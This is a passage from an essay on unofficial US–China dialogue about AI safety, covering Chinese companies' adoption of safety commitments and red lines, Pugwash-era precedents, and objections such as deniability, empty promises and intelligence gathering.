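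Ideas have moved into companies more visibly. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris in 2025. The Chinese industry alliance wrote its own version of the commitments for 17 companies. Singer and colleagues see this as a model for cooperation, in which foreign ideas spread when they fit China's interests. They advise foreigners to worry less about formal structures. But the most demanding part of an idea can be dropped in the process, as the thresholds were.

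DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is the clearest case of a company adopting researchers' work as a rule. Its red lines came from the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which are both in regular contact with foreign researchers. Nobody from DeepSeek had signed the first four IDAIS statements, so the ideas seem to have reached the company through Chinese organisations that could explain them in Chinese and in terms a developer could use. But the policy has not yet changed much, because DeepSeek can take it off its website within a day.

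### The case against unofficial dialogue

Chinese scientists cannot speak freely or bind anyone, as critics point out, but the same was true of the Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences. Moscow chose its delegates, watched them and hoped to use them for propaganda, and at least one participant was a KGB agent. Some delegates still changed their minds. The monitoring may even have helped, because American arguments reached Soviet leaders through reports on the meetings. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence, and their dispute drew the leadership's attention.

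The participants' lack of authority is also part of the purpose of Track 2. Edelman says that it lets governments explore ideas with "total deniability". An official can let a professor suggest an idea and disown it if it goes badly. But an American who hears only agreement from Chinese participants can't tell whether they are sincere, cautious or following instructions.

A stronger objection is that dialogue makes empty promises look credible. Kimmel says that both governments may want talks so they can look responsible while doing nothing. He cites the short-lived, unenforceable 2015 agreement in which China and the United States promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Joint statements on AI carry the same risk, and a photograph of famous scientists in Shanghai improves China's image even if no Chinese company tests its models.

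Organisers can reduce this risk by asking for things that outsiders can check. Foreign researchers could point out that Zhipu had promised a safety framework and had not published one on time. A statement that AI should remain under human control contains nothing they could check. By that standard, the Beijing red lines were more useful than the London declaration's general call for joint action, though neither has stopped a model's release.

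The Chinese state may also use dialogues to gather information. Publicly documented cases involving AI safety meetings are hard to find, but this is weak reassurance because successful intelligence work stays secret. It is sensible to assume that Chinese participants report what they hear, and that some American participants brief their own government. Scientists can limit this risk by discussing only published work and leaving out staff who know a company's unreleased models. Leaving out those staff has a drawback, because they are the people who could bring a safety practice back to their laboratories.

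Researchers might do more good by working at home than by meeting their Chinese counterparts. American companies build the most capable models, so an American who persuades one of them to adopt a safety rule affects those models directly. Adler's history supports this view, since part of the US government accepted the case for limiting missile defences before the idea spread to Moscow. Contact requires little money, though. The American branch of Pugwash estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, equivalent to roughly $500,000 in 2019, and it usually managed on about half of that. The time required matters more than the money, because contact occupies a few dozen senior people, some of whom could otherwise be testing models or advising legislators.

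Work at home and contact abroad can also support each other. In April 1985 the American arms control advocate Jeremy Stone told people in Moscow that legal arguments would not stop President Reagan's missile defence plan, known as Star Wars, but that the plan would lose its political support in the United States if both countries cut their offensive weapons. Chinese restraint could affect American politics in the same way. President Trump has answered the call for a slowdown by pointing to the American lead over China. An American researcher who knows which risks Chinese laboratories test for and which they ignore can give legislators a better answer to that argument. Xue Lan made the case in person at Senator Sanders's meeting in Washington in April 2026, though there is no sign yet that it changed a vote.
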